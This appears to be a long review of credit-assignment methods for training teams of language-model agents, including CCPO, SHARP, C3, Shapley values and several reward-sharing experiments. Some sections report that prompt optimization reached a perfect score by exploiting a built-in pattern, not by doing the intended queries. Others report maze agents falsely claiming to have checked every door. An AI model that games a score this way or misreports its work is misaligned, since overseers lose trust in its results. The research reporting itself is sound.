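At the start, about half of the teams had an agent that never sent its number. With the team reward, agents learned to send their number to everyone once, immediately, before reading any messages. The proportion that read first fell from 20% to 0.4%. Training favored this because, early on, the few teams in which every agent broadcast once succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged direct messages on the same problem. By the end, most of the remaining failures were copying errors by an agent that had received all four numbers.

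Imitation worked less well. It reproduced successful teams' redundant messages as well as their useful ones, and in 38% of the teams that failed late in training, at least one agent had still never sent a message.

Under individual rewards, agents learned to wait. The proportion that read before sending rose to 48%, and many stopped sending messages at all. Late in training, 74% of failed teams had an agent that never sent a message. At one point the typical message went unread for 69 seconds because its recipients were also waiting. Jha and colleagues call this a social dilemma, similar to the public goods games in which Zarov and colleagues also tested Avalon-M1. Every agent would be more likely to answer correctly if they all shared their numbers, but an agent's own number is useful only to the others.

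The advantages show how training produces this result. Suppose eight teams attempt a problem, and only one agent in one team gets the list right, using a number that its teammate B sent. Ignoring the token deduction, the advantages are:

| | Team reward | Individual reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that answered correctly | +2.65 | +5.57 |
| B, which sent the number | +2.65 | −0.18 |
| Agents in the seven other teams | −0.38 | −0.18 |

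When rewards are individual, Jha and colleagues compare all 32 agents with one another, including teammates. Training therefore makes B's message slightly less likely, even though the only success depended on it. If B had kept quiet, nobody would have succeeded, every advantage would have been zero, and B's behavior would not have changed.

This happens even though all four agents run on the same weights. A network that always shared its numbers would win more often in every role. Training doesn't produce such a network because it credits each token only with the reward of the agent that wrote it.

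Judging by their written reasoning, the agents weren't trying to exploit each other. All the teams had the same prompt, which said that everyone shared the reward, even when agents were rewarded individually. Late in training, agents that never sent a message mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of their turns, and planned to send their number in 47%. Often a teammate's message arrived while they were still thinking, and they turned to their inbox and never sent their number. Of the agents interrupted in this way on their first turn, 54% never sent anything, compared with 16% of the others. Training with the team reward solved this problem because agents learned to think so briefly at the start that they sent their number before anyone could interrupt them.

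Jha and colleagues also checked whether agents did better by staying silent. In the last 50 of the 200 updates with individual rewards, agents that never sent a message were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for those that did. However, the silent agents' teams succeeded 6.1 percentage points less often than other teams on the same problem. Interruptions may explain some of the silent agents' advantage. An interrupted agent was more likely to stay silent, and it had usually just received a number, which would have helped it whether or not it sent its own.

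### Searching a maze

In the other task, each agent explores its own copy of a maze that branches like a tree. Every junction has three doors leading deeper, and one of the 27 rooms at the far ends is the exit. Searching the whole maze can take 780 moves, which is more than an agent usually has. The team wins when any agent reaches the exit. An agent can succeed alone, but a team can save time if its members tell each other which branches they are searching and which are empty.

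The agents ran on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which the researchers first trained on demonstrations by scripted searchers. The scripted searchers announced each branch they entered and reported any they found empty. For agents trained to work alone, the demonstrations showed the same kind of search without the messages.

| Four agents in the maze | Success |
|---|---|
| Team reward, with messages | 89.6% |
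| Individual reward, with messages | 90.6% |
| Team reward, no messages | 70.3% |
| Agents trained alone, best-of-N | 80.2% |

Messages clearly helped the teams. Without them, agents tended to go through the same first door, and they did badly when the exit was behind the third. With messages, they spread out and did about equally well whichever door led to the exit.

The type of reward made no measurable difference. Jha and colleagues explain that a teammate's reports help an agent reach the exit and so earn its own reward. That is a reason to read messages, but not to send them. Under individual rewards, only the agent that reaches the exit earns anything, and the attempt ends there, so telling a teammate about an empty branch helps a competitor. (Announcing a branch may be worth more to the sender, because it can keep the others out.)

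The demonstrations are probably a better explanation. They had already raised success to 84.9% before any reinforcement learning, and the teams kept using the same two kinds of message throughout training. Without demonstrations, even the team reward reached only 13.5%, and the researchers didn't test individual rewards under that condition. The maze results therefore show that teams that had already learned to share kept sharing through 200 updates with individual rewards, but not whether individual rewards would have taught them to share.

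The messages weren't always reliable, even with a shared reward. When an agent reported a branch as empty after seeing at most half of it, the exit was in that branch 13% of the time. Most of these false reports said the agent had checked every door. In 32% of the teams that failed under the team reward, at least one agent had read a false report about the branch that contained the exit.

The advantage over best-of-N is also modest. The 9.4-point lead in the table is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though a 7.3-point lead with six agents is. In the number task, teams trained with four agents still led imitation by more than 50 points when run with eight agents and 18 points with twelve, but every method did poorly with sixteen.

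All of these results come from small models, two tasks and one training run per condition. Repeating the test six times shows how much a trained model's score varies, but not how much a second training run would differ. The 80-point gap between team and individual rewards is unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run, but the smaller differences in the maze could easily be.

### Paying to warn someone else

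*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests Holmstrom's condition more directly, but with models that were not trained together. The models played the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, in which an agent can give up some reward to warn another agent of a danger.

In the basic version, each of two agents has a case with four options. Every option has a visible value, but one is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. The correct choice is the most valuable safe option. For example, if the options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the one worth 13 is unsafe, the agent should choose the one worth 8.

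At the start, each agent must either answer an easy question about its own case, which earns 0.35, or query the other agent's case. A query costs 0.10 and reveals the unsafe option there. An agent that has made a query can post an anonymous warning, and both agents then make their final choices. An agent earns 0.15 for its own correct choice and another 0.50 if both are correct. If the agents pass on and follow warnings correctly, and an unwarned agent chooses wrongly, an agent's rewards are:

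| | Other agent queries | Other agent answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both query. But an agent that queries alone ends up with −0.10, so querying is worth the risk only if the other agent is more than 90% likely to query too.

To remove this uncertainty, Malenfant scripted the other agent's behavior so that a query always led to team success and answering the easy question always prevented it. He then varied the query cost k and the tested agent's share α of the team bonus, which was worth 1.0 in total. The agent always received a warning about its own case, so it earned the 0.15 either way. A query therefore paid 0.15 + α − k, while the easy question paid 0.15 + 0.35. Querying is the better choice for the agent when

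α > 0.35 + k

With a query cost of 0.10, the boundary is a share of 0.45. At a share of 0.40, a query yields the agent 0.45 and the easy question yields 0.50, so the agent loses 0.05 by helping. The team would still gain 1.0 from the query and give up 0.45, which is the query cost plus the lost 0.35.

Five models each made 3,015 decisions with different costs and shares. The table shows how often they queried.

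| Model | Helping loses 0.05 | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 | All cases in which helping is a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

Sol and Nemotron followed the boundary almost perfectly. Opus switched sharply near it, but often helped when the loss was larger. Muse usually helped at a loss, and Fable almost always did. Every model correctly answered at least 99.7% of the test questions about the payoffs, so those that helped at a loss hadn't misunderstood them. In one case, Fable explained that it wouldn't "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain."

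Sol was following its private payoff, as the prompt instructed the models to do. The game also described the danger to the other agent as "unsafe", which may have triggered the models' safety training. The game therefore doesn't establish that Fable is a good teammate or that Sol is a selfish one.

In the full game, with no scripted partner, the models ranked very differently. Sol queried every time and its teams always succeeded. Fable queried only 26.7% of the time and its teams never succeeded, partly because many of its replies were in the wrong format. Sol also kept querying when self-interest favored not querying. When a query cost 0.20, an agent that expected its partner to query would have earned 0.50 by not querying and 0.45 by querying, but Sol still queried 77.8% of the time. Its rate fell to 4.4% only when the cost reached 0.40, where the agents were better off if neither queried.

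Larger groups made cooperation harder because the team bonus required every agent to choose correctly. Opus queried 90% of the time in groups of two but 14.7% of the time in groups of ten. Sol still queried 96% of the time in groups of ten, but its teams succeeded only 69% of the time, about the rate expected if each agent is right 96% of the time.

Querying more often was not enough for teams to succeed. Malenfant trained the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on scripted examples of good play, which raised its query rate from 0.4% to 74.5%. Its teams still succeeded less than 1% of the time, because the agents seldom turned the information they obtained into a correct choice.

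### A perfect score with almost no queries

Malenfant also tried to improve the models' play by rewriting their prompts with GEPA, which leaves the weights unchanged. A model reads records of its own attempts and their scores, proposes new instructions, and keeps those that score higher. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

This was possible because the unsafe option always had the highest value, a pattern Malenfant deliberately built into the game. The pattern becomes visible only over many scored attempts. In three separate runs, Muse's prompts came to include the same rule, which was to treat the most valuable option as unsafe and choose the next one. An agent that follows this rule can also answer its own easy question, so it can earn the full 1.00, compared with 0.55 if both agents query.

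A query has no value to the team if the agents can already predict what it will reveal. Muse's agents had found a way to avoid needing the work, rather than leaving it to each other, so Holmstrom's condition no longer described their choice.

To check that the prompts depended on the pattern, Malenfant changed the pattern and kept the prompts fixed. Team success fell to 12.5% when an option's safety was unrelated to its value, and to zero when the least valuable option was always unsafe. Muse with its original prompt succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in these versions, respectively, so the game had not become harder. In the reversed version, the optimized agents never chose an unsafe option, but they failed because they kept rejecting the best option, which was now safe.

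Opus also reached 100% team success in all three of its runs before the pattern changed. One prompt had it query every time, and it still succeeded every time after the change. The other two relied on the pattern and failed after the change, just as Muse's had. The game score differed between the two kinds of prompt even before the change, because querying lowers it, both directly and through the reward an agent gives up to query. On the validation games, the two prompts that relied on the pattern scored 1.00 and the one that always queried scored 0.55.

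### Rewarding a query for what it changes

Malenfant's remedy is CREDIT, short for "Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer". It still uses GEPA to propose new prompts but changes how it tests and scores them.

CREDIT first makes four versions of each practice game. In each of the two cases, the unsafe option is either the most valuable or the second most valuable. The versions look identical to the agents, so no rule based only on what they can see will work in all four.

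It then replays each version with and without an agent's query and compares the team's scores, which is a form of counterfactual credit. The query earns credit only if it beats the best alternative in every version, after subtracting its cost and the reward the agent gave up. The prompts improve in stages. The agents first learn when to query, then how to write and use the warning, and finally practice all three together.

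With CREDIT prompts, Muse and Opus queried every time and their teams always succeeded, whichever option was unsafe. Smaller models improved less. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo queried 99% of the time under the original pattern, but its teams succeeded only 42.2% of the time because its agents often failed to pass on or use the warning. With ordinary GEPA, its teams succeeded 2.9% of the time.

But it isn't clear that the counterfactual credit itself was responsible. If both agents query and play correctly, the average score is 0.55. If one answers its easy question instead, the average falls to 0.20 when the unwarned agent chooses wrongly, but rises to 0.775 when it guesses right. Since a guess will be right in some of the four versions, querying doesn't score higher in all of them and so earns no credit. This happened with Opus, whose final prompts earned zero credit on every validation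 game.

The first stage changed Opus's behavior because it instead compares the worst result of each choice, which is 0.55 for querying and 0.20 for not querying. The prompts from this stage told Opus to query whenever it couldn't see the other case's unsafe option, which it never can in this game. One of Muse's prompts ended with an instruction to always query.

These prompts make the agents query even when querying is useless. In the reversed version of the game, the most valuable option is always safe, so agents can earn 1.00 each by choosing it without consulting each other. The CREDIT agents exchange accurate warnings but lose reward by querying, and earn 0.55.

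## How can each agent be credited for what it contributed?

Suppose a team succeeds 60% of the time when agent B idles and 70% of the time when B works. B's work is worth having, but no single attempt can prove it, because the team often succeeds without B's help and often fails despite it. Over n attempts of each kind, the measured gap between the two success rates has a standard error of

√(0.6 · 0.4 / n + 0.7 · 0.3 / n) = √(0.45 / n)

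The true gap of 0.10 equals two standard errors when n = 180, so the team needs 360 attempts, 180 of each kind, to distinguish B's contribution from chance. Smaller contributions require far more attempts, about 4,800 of each kind if B's work raised success from 60% to only 62%.

A team reward teaches B at roughly this pace, and until the chance effects average out, luck can carry B towards idleness.

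Counterfactual credit is meant to reduce the number of attempts needed to detect agent B's contribution. It compares each attempt with a second version in which B did something else. Suppose B's work rescues 10% of attempts, never does harm, and is the only difference between the two versions. The difference in result is then 1 in a tenth of the pairs and 0 in the rest, so the average difference is 0.1, with a standard error of 0.3/√n for n pairs. With 36 pairs the standard error is 0.05, which puts the average two standard errors above zero. In practice the reduction is smaller than in this best case, because language models pick their words partly at random and the rest of the attempt usually changes too.

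### Difference rewards, COMA and Shapley values

The main definitions of credit are older than language-model teams. To compare them, suppose agent A alone succeeds 60% of the time, agent B alone 30%, and both together 70%, and that the team always fails if neither does any work.

The difference reward is the team's result minus the result without the agent:

D_i = R(team) − R(team without i)

The difference reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for A and 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 for B. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer in 2001. An agent's behavior affects only the first term, so it can raise its difference reward only by raising the team's result. However, every agent needs its own rerun. In many tasks an agent also can't be removed, so a default action has to replace its own, and it is often unclear which action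 to choose.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, raised both objections and proposed COMA, which avoids them. They built it for small networks that controlled units in the strategy game StarCraft. During training, a second network called the critic estimates the team's expected result, Q, for every action open to one agent while the other agents' actions stay the same. The baseline is the average of these estimates, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each action:

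A_i = Q(action taken) − Σ (probability of each action × its Q)

If A always works and B works half the time, B's baseline is 0.65, so working has an advantage of +0.05 and idling has one of −0.05. Once B works 90% of the time, the baseline is 0.69, and the advantages are +0.01 for working and −0.09 for idling. COMA therefore compares B's action with B's usual behavior, rather than with B's absence as the difference reward does.

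An agent's Shapley value, a measure introduced in 1953, is the average amount the agent adds across every order in which the agents could join the team one at a time. Suppose a team has two agents, A and B. If A joins first, A adds 0.6 and B then adds 0.1. If B joins first, B adds 0.3 and A then adds 0.4. A's Shapley value is therefore 0.5 and B's is 0.2.

| Credit when both work | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
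| Team reward | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Difference reward | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| COMA, if each usually works half the time | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the team's result. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) calls this "efficiency" and lists it among their attractive properties. Shapley values also take the most computation, because they require a result for every possible subset of the team, and a team of ten agents has 1,024 subsets.

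COMA doesn't carry over directly to language models either. Its critic outputs a value for each possible action, which works for a few game moves but not for all the messages an agent could write. The 2026 methods instead rerun part of the conversation and score the new result. Dr. MAMR's influence bonus, by contrast, depends on how a message changes the next message rather than on whether the team succeeds.

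### CCPO: asking the Solver to work alone

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train a pair of agents in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver reads it and answers. In their method, CCPO, the pair attempts each problem four times, and the Solver then answers it four more times without the Thinker's reasoning. The Thinker's credit for an attempt is the team's result minus the result of one solo answer, which makes it a difference reward.

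CCPO next rescales these credits, squashes extreme values, and compares the four attempts with each other as GRPO does. This last step undoes much of the purpose. Suppose the team solves a problem four times out of four, and the Solver alone solves it twice:

| Attempt | Team | Solver alone | Thinker's credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
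| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With a team reward, all four advantages would be zero. With CCPO, the Thinker's first and fourth messages become less likely and the other two more likely, although all four led to a correct answer. The solo answers didn't depend on these messages and were matched to the team attempts arbitrarily. The comparison showed that the Thinker raised success from 50% to 100%, but the advantages don't reflect this improvement because it raised all four credits by the same amount on average.

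Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, as long as the solo result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. They present this as reassurance, but it also means the subtraction can only reduce noise, not give the Thinker a new incentive. They compare subtracting the solo result with subtracting nothing, whereas GRPO already subtracts the group average.

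The Solver's reward changes more. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver has no difference reward. Its reward instead mixes the team's result with its own solo result, giving more weight to the team's result if the Thinker has helped in the past. When the Thinker's average contribution is zero, the weights are equal. The Solver therefore keeps a strong incentive to do well alone, which could account for some of CCPO's gains.

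CCPO's gains are small. The researchers trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared CCPO with a baseline that used a ReMA-style team reward. On MATH500, CCPO solved 5 to 11 more problems than the baseline, a gain of 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On the much smaller AMC23, it solved six more with the smallest model and five fewer with Qwen2.5-7B. Each figure comes from a single run. CCPO's solo answers also add four messages to the eight that the pair writes for each problem, and the researchers didn't give the baseline extra computation to match.

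After training, removing the Thinker's message at test time lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 4.6 points for the smallest model and by about 1.5 points for the other two models tested. The Solvers used the messages but kept most of their accuracy without them.

The same paper also describes SEPO, a method that needs less computation, in which the Thinker and Solver grade themselves and each other. A correct answer earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, and the grades change this reward by at most 0.2. An agent that overrates itself gains a little when the team succeeds and loses a little when it fails. SEPO did about as well as CCPO in the experiments that compared them.

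### SHARP: hiding one worker at a time

Larger teams make Shapley values attractive in principle, because many workers may share the credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, whose name contains "Shapley", for teams in which a planner hands subtasks to workers that search the web or run code. But SHARP doesn't evaluate the subsets that a Shapley value requires. It hides one worker's contribution, lets the planner answer without it, and subtracts the new result from the original one. This is the difference reward again. In the two-agent example it would give B 0.1, not 0.2. (*CASI* (2026) does evaluate subsets, but of search actions rather than of agents.)

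Each worker's total reward is

0.9 · team result + 0.9 · own credit + 0.1 · share of valid tool calls

If the team succeeds, SHARP gives a reward of up to 1.9 to a worker the team could not have succeeded without, and up to 1.0 to one that made no difference. It then compares each agent's reward with that agent's average over eight attempts.

In one example, the planner had to say what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. A worker found the figure, 92%. When the worker's report was hidden, the planner guessed 85% from memory, so the worker earned full credit.

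The paper's example of a harmful worker is less convincing. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the planner repeated this. With the report hidden, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", evidently the answer the benchmark expected, so the worker received negative credit for being right. Crediting agents individually can't correct a mistake in the team's score.

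The team ran on Qwen3-8B and trained on 5,975 MuSiQue questions, each of which takes several linked facts to answer. The table shows its scores on four benchmarks. MATPO is a planner-worker team trained with a team reward.

| | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
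| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

The paper's headline gain of 14.05% over multi-agent baselines is relative, and one of those baselines is an untrained team. The lead over MATPO is 1.75 points. More than half of that lead comes from MuSiQue, whose test set has 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. On MuSiQue, crediting only the planner gave 47.6 and crediting only the workers gave 48.0, both too close to MATPO's 47.0 to rule out chance.

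Hiding the workers one by one roughly doubled the time for a training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. Only 13% of its calls to workers were useful, and 4% were harmful. In the other 83%, hiding the worker didn't change whether the answer was right.

### C3: rerunning the conversation from a recorded point

A team can also learn which of several messages was best by trying them all. In *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called C3, which runs the conversation with each message. They have since retitled the paper *The Trace Is the State*, and C3 is the method in both versions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, wrongly describes C3 as using a language model to guess how the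 conversation would have gone.

The method keeps the transcript up to the point where an agent is about to write. The agent then writes several alternative messages, and the rest of the team continues from each one to the end. A message's credit is the average result that followed it, minus the average result that followed the alternatives. This is COMA's comparison with the agent's usual behavior, except that it uses results from real reruns instead of a critic's estimates.

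In the main experiment, a Reasoner writes two plans for each problem, and an Actor writes four answers to each plan. Suppose three of the four answers are right under the first plan and one is right under the second:

| | Right answers | Plan's credit | Credit of a right answer | Credit of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 3 of 4 | +0.50 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| Plan 2 | 1 of 4 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −0.33 |

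The first plan becomes more likely even though the Actor once answered wrongly when following it. A right answer from the bad plan gets three times as much credit as one from the good plan, because all the other answers from the bad plan were wrong.

This arrangement also takes fewer messages. Two plans and eight answers take 10, while eight separate attempts by two agents take 16. But C3 can only choose between messages that the agent writes. A solver like ReMA's after 150 training steps would write mostly blank alternatives, and these would all earn zero.

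The critic used in older methods is a poor substitute for the reruns. Chen and colleagues trained one on C3's own data and tested whether it could rank four alternative plans by quality. As a reference, they ran 16 fresh continuations of each plan. The critic's rankings correlated at 0.29 with the reference, while C3's, from four continuations, correlated at 0.69. A second set of 16 continuations correlated with the first at only 0.73, so C3 came close to the best achievable score. Giving the critic up to four times as much data didn't close the gap.

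The experiments trained Qwen3-4B with C3, with MAPPO, which uses a critic, and with MAGRPO, the team-reward method of Liu and colleagues. With each message limited to 512 tokens, C3 scored 82.8 on MATH500, MAGRPO 74.5 and MAPPO 69.3. These scores are averages over five training runs, so C3's lead over MAGRPO is unlikely to be due to chance.

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the differences on MATH500 almost vanished. The untrained team scored 88.5, MAPPO 88.9 and C3 89.5, while MAGRPO reached 89.0 before its training broke down. The untrained team with 2,048 tokens thus beat the best trained team with 512. Much of C3's eight-point lead may therefore come from learning faster how to fit a solution into 512 tokens. C3 kept a clearer advantage on AMC23, scoring 81.1 against MAPPO's 78.3, though this comparison used only one trained model per method. It also needed 37% fewer training tokens than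 MAPPO.

### Longer chains of agents

C3's credits become unreliable in longer chains. To measure this, Chen and colleagues had the first agent write four alternative messages, continued each four times, and split the continuations in half. If the credits are reliable, the messages should rank in the same order in both halves.

| Team | Correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| Two agents, one turn each | 0.64 |
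| Two agents, two turns each | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 |
| Chain of three | 0.16 |
| Chain of five | 0.15 |
| Chain of ten | 0.01 |

In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, and the later agents include a critic, a reviser and two checkers. One restatement is hardly better than another, so the rankings are almost entirely due to chance. This is the problem from the 60% and 70% example, with a much smaller gap. Based on the paper's figures for signal and noise, making the chain of ten as reliable as the pair would take more than 200 continuations of each message instead of four, and each continuation involves nine agents.

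C3 also requires the transcript to contain everything that affects what happens next. That holds for agents that only exchange text about a mathematics problem. If an agent has changed a database or booked a flight, restoring the transcript doesn't undo that action. The developers would have to record and restore those effects too, along with any memory the agents keep outside the conversation.

### What a missing message does to the partner

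CCPO and SHARP credit an agent by comparing the team's results with and without its message, but its partner may never have gone without a message in training. Suppose the Thinker's messages contain nothing useful, but the Solver has come to depend on receiving one. The pair might succeed 70% of the time with the message and 60% without it, so the Thinker would appear to contribute 10 percentage points.

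Chen and colleagues prove that more reruns don't help, because they only measure the same misleading difference more precisely. They also tested how large the difference is by deleting the first agent's message in a chain of three on 150 problems. In the 52 cases where the message strongly affected the final answer and some alternatives did better than others, deleting it changed the success rate by 20 percentage points on average. The increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, leaving an average loss of 2 points. Part of the 20 points must be chance, since each success rate with the message present was estimated from 16 continuations.

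They call this difference a bias, while Li and colleagues call it the Thinker's contribution. Whether it does any harm depends on what the credit is for. The credit of a message by removal splits into two parts:

result with this message − result with none = (result with this message − usual result) + (usual result − result with none)

The second part is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point, so it can't make one message look better than another. It cancels out when training compares several attempts from the same point. It does matter if someone uses the credit to decide whether the team needs a Thinker, or to compare the Thinker with another agent. Adding the solo result to the Solver's reward, as CCPO does, probably helps here because it encourages the Solver to remain competent without a message.

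### A separate average for each agent

The separate baselines that *Dr. MAS* uses need no reruns. The advantage of agent k depends on its own mean reward, μ_k, and its own standard deviation, σ_k:

A = (R − μ_k) / σ_k

This matters when agents take part in different attempts. Suppose a team makes eight attempts and five succeed, so the mean is 0.625. The team calls in agent C only when it is stuck, which happens in four attempts, one of which succeeds. Measured against the team's mean, C gets +0.375 once and −0.625 three times, so training discourages most of what C does. Measured against C's own mean of 0.25, it gets +0.75 once and −0.25 three times, which sum to zero. Training then favors what C did in the attempt that succeeded.

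The separate average can't show whether calling C was a good idea, because C's mean and advantages would be the same if C had caused the three failures. If every agent takes part in every attempt and receives the same team reward, all the averages are equal and the method changes nothing.

Giving each agent its own mean and standard deviation makes training steadier. When all agents shared both, training was unstable and improved slowly. Separating only the mean or only the standard deviation helped, but separating both worked best. On Qwen3-8B with shared weights, the method outscored *Stronger-MAS* on three mathematics benchmarks, by 4.8, 4.2 and 2.5 points. With separate weights, it did better on two of the three.

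### When two agents do the same work

Suppose A and B both find the same fact, and the team succeeds 60% of the time whether it has one of them or both. Removing either one changes nothing, so both difference rewards are zero. Now suppose the team succeeds 70% of the time with both agents and never with only one. Each difference reward is then 0.7, and their sum is twice the team's success rate.

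| | A alone | B alone | Both | Difference reward, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Each indispensable | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The number task of Jha and colleagues, where the team needs all four agents' numbers, is close to the second case. Difference rewards would have given full credit to the teammate whose number made possible the only success, whereas individual rewards slightly discouraged that contribution.

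When two agents duplicate each other's work, giving each zero credit correctly reflects that the team loses nothing if only one stops. But both agents learn from the same attempts, so if writing carries even a small penalty, both have a reason to stop at the same time, and success then falls from 60% to zero.

Shapley values avoid this by splitting the credit. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) applies them to teams that search documents for contradictions. When two members report the same finding, they share the credit. Each wrong claim counts against the member that made it.

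But splitting the credit distorts incentives in another way. If A has already found the fact, B can raise its own Shapley value from 0 to 0.3 by finding it again, although the team gains nothing. If the team needs both agents, B's work adds 0.7 to the team's result but only 0.35 to B's credit, so B would score higher by idling if working carried a penalty of 0.5. This is the problem Holmstrom described with dividing a team's whole output among its members. Difference rewards avoid it because they don't have to add up to the team's result.

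### When the orchestrator decides who exists

All these definitions assume a fixed list of agents. An orchestrator chooses its workers during the task, and its most important contribution may be choosing the right ones or using none at all. SHARP gives its planner λ times the average credit of the workers, counting negative credits as zero. The table shows this calculation for a team that succeeds.

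| Workers the planner uses | Workers' credits | Planner's credit |
|---|---|---|
| One that finds a needed fact | 1 | λ |
| The same one, plus one that adds nothing | 1 and 0 | λ/2 |
| Two that find the same needed fact | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| None, because the planner knows the answer | None | Undefined |

This discourages waste, but it also discourages the planner from having a second worker check the first worker's output. If the undefined case counts as zero, a planner that can answer the question itself gets more reward for delegating it to a worker.

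It is also unclear what "without the worker" should mean. SHARP hides the worker's report and has the planner answer anyway, as in the example where it guessed 85%, so the worker's credit partly depends on how well the planner guesses. A planner that had never had this worker might have used another or searched differently. Separate averages also mean little when the second worker may look up a date in one attempt and run code in the next.

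C3 offers a way around these problems because the decision to hire three workers is a message. The team could return to that point, try hiring one worker or five, and compare the results without defining what any absent worker would have done. Chen and colleagues require only that the transcript record such decisions. But they tested fixed teams, and Zhang notes that C3 needs more computation as the transcript gets longer and the number of messages grows. For an orchestrator with 100 workers, testing each alternative would mean rerunning up to 100 workers several times.

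## Is one shared reward enough to train the whole team?

Rerunning conversations to find out what each agent contributed can multiply the compute needed for training, so it only makes sense if a plain team reward teaches the agents too little. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Skeptics point out that when every agent receives the same reward, each agent's update depends on the luck of all the others, and that this gets worse as the team grows. Moonshot froze Kimi K2.5's workers partly for this reason. Others think the luck averages out if training compares enough whole teams on the same problems, without anyone having to measure individual contributions. In Jha and colleagues' number task, a team reward raised success from 1.6% to 93.2%, which supports this view.

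### The same dispute over StarCraft

Researchers first had this argument about small game-playing networks. Many assumed that a team reward needs special handling and built methods such as COMA and QMix to provide it. QMix, like the value decomposition of Sunehag and colleagues, learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team. A common test was a set of StarCraft battles in which each agent controls one unit and all share one reward.

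The plain alternative was proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that takes its baseline from a second network and doesn't estimate what any one agent contributed. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, reported that PPO matched or beat the specialized methods, even when each agent learned independently. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, judged that those results still trailed QMix's overall. They tuned PPO more carefully and searched just as widely for good QMix settings. PPO then did at least as well as QMix on most of the 23 battle maps, with the same amount of practice.

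The choice of baseline did matter in larger teams. Yu and colleagues ran PPO with two versions of the network that predicts the reward. One received only what a single agent could see, and the other also received information about the rest of the game. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, both versions scored about 24 out of 25 with two players, but with five players the limited version scored 20.8 and the fuller one 23.0. In the largest StarCraft battle, with 27 units against 30, the limited version won 69.5% of games, the fuller one won up to 93.8%, and QMix won 39.1%. Better reward prediction therefore helped large teams without assigning credit to individual agents.

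*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) trained each algorithm once on team rewards alone and once on individual rewards alone, in a game where every agent could see everything. The team rewards did no harm, even to agents that learned independently.

These networks picked from a short list of moves, and in StarCraft they trained for up to 10 million steps. A language model may write thousands of tokens in one attempt and gets far fewer attempts, so it wasn't clear whether the result would carry over.

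### Three agents and a router

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested the question on language models. In their teams, every agent answers the same question separately, a router picks one answer, and only that answer gets a grade. They compared several ways of turning the grade into a reward for each agent:

- Shared reward gives the grade to every agent.
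- Winner-take-all gives the grade to the agent whose answer the router picked, and zero to the others.
- Removal credit is a difference reward. It subtracts the grade expected if the router had only the other agents' answers to choose from.

Suppose the router picks A's answer 80% of the time and B's 20% of the time. The average rewards are then:

| Who is right | Shared reward | Winner-take-all, for A | Removal credit, for A |
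|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Only B | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

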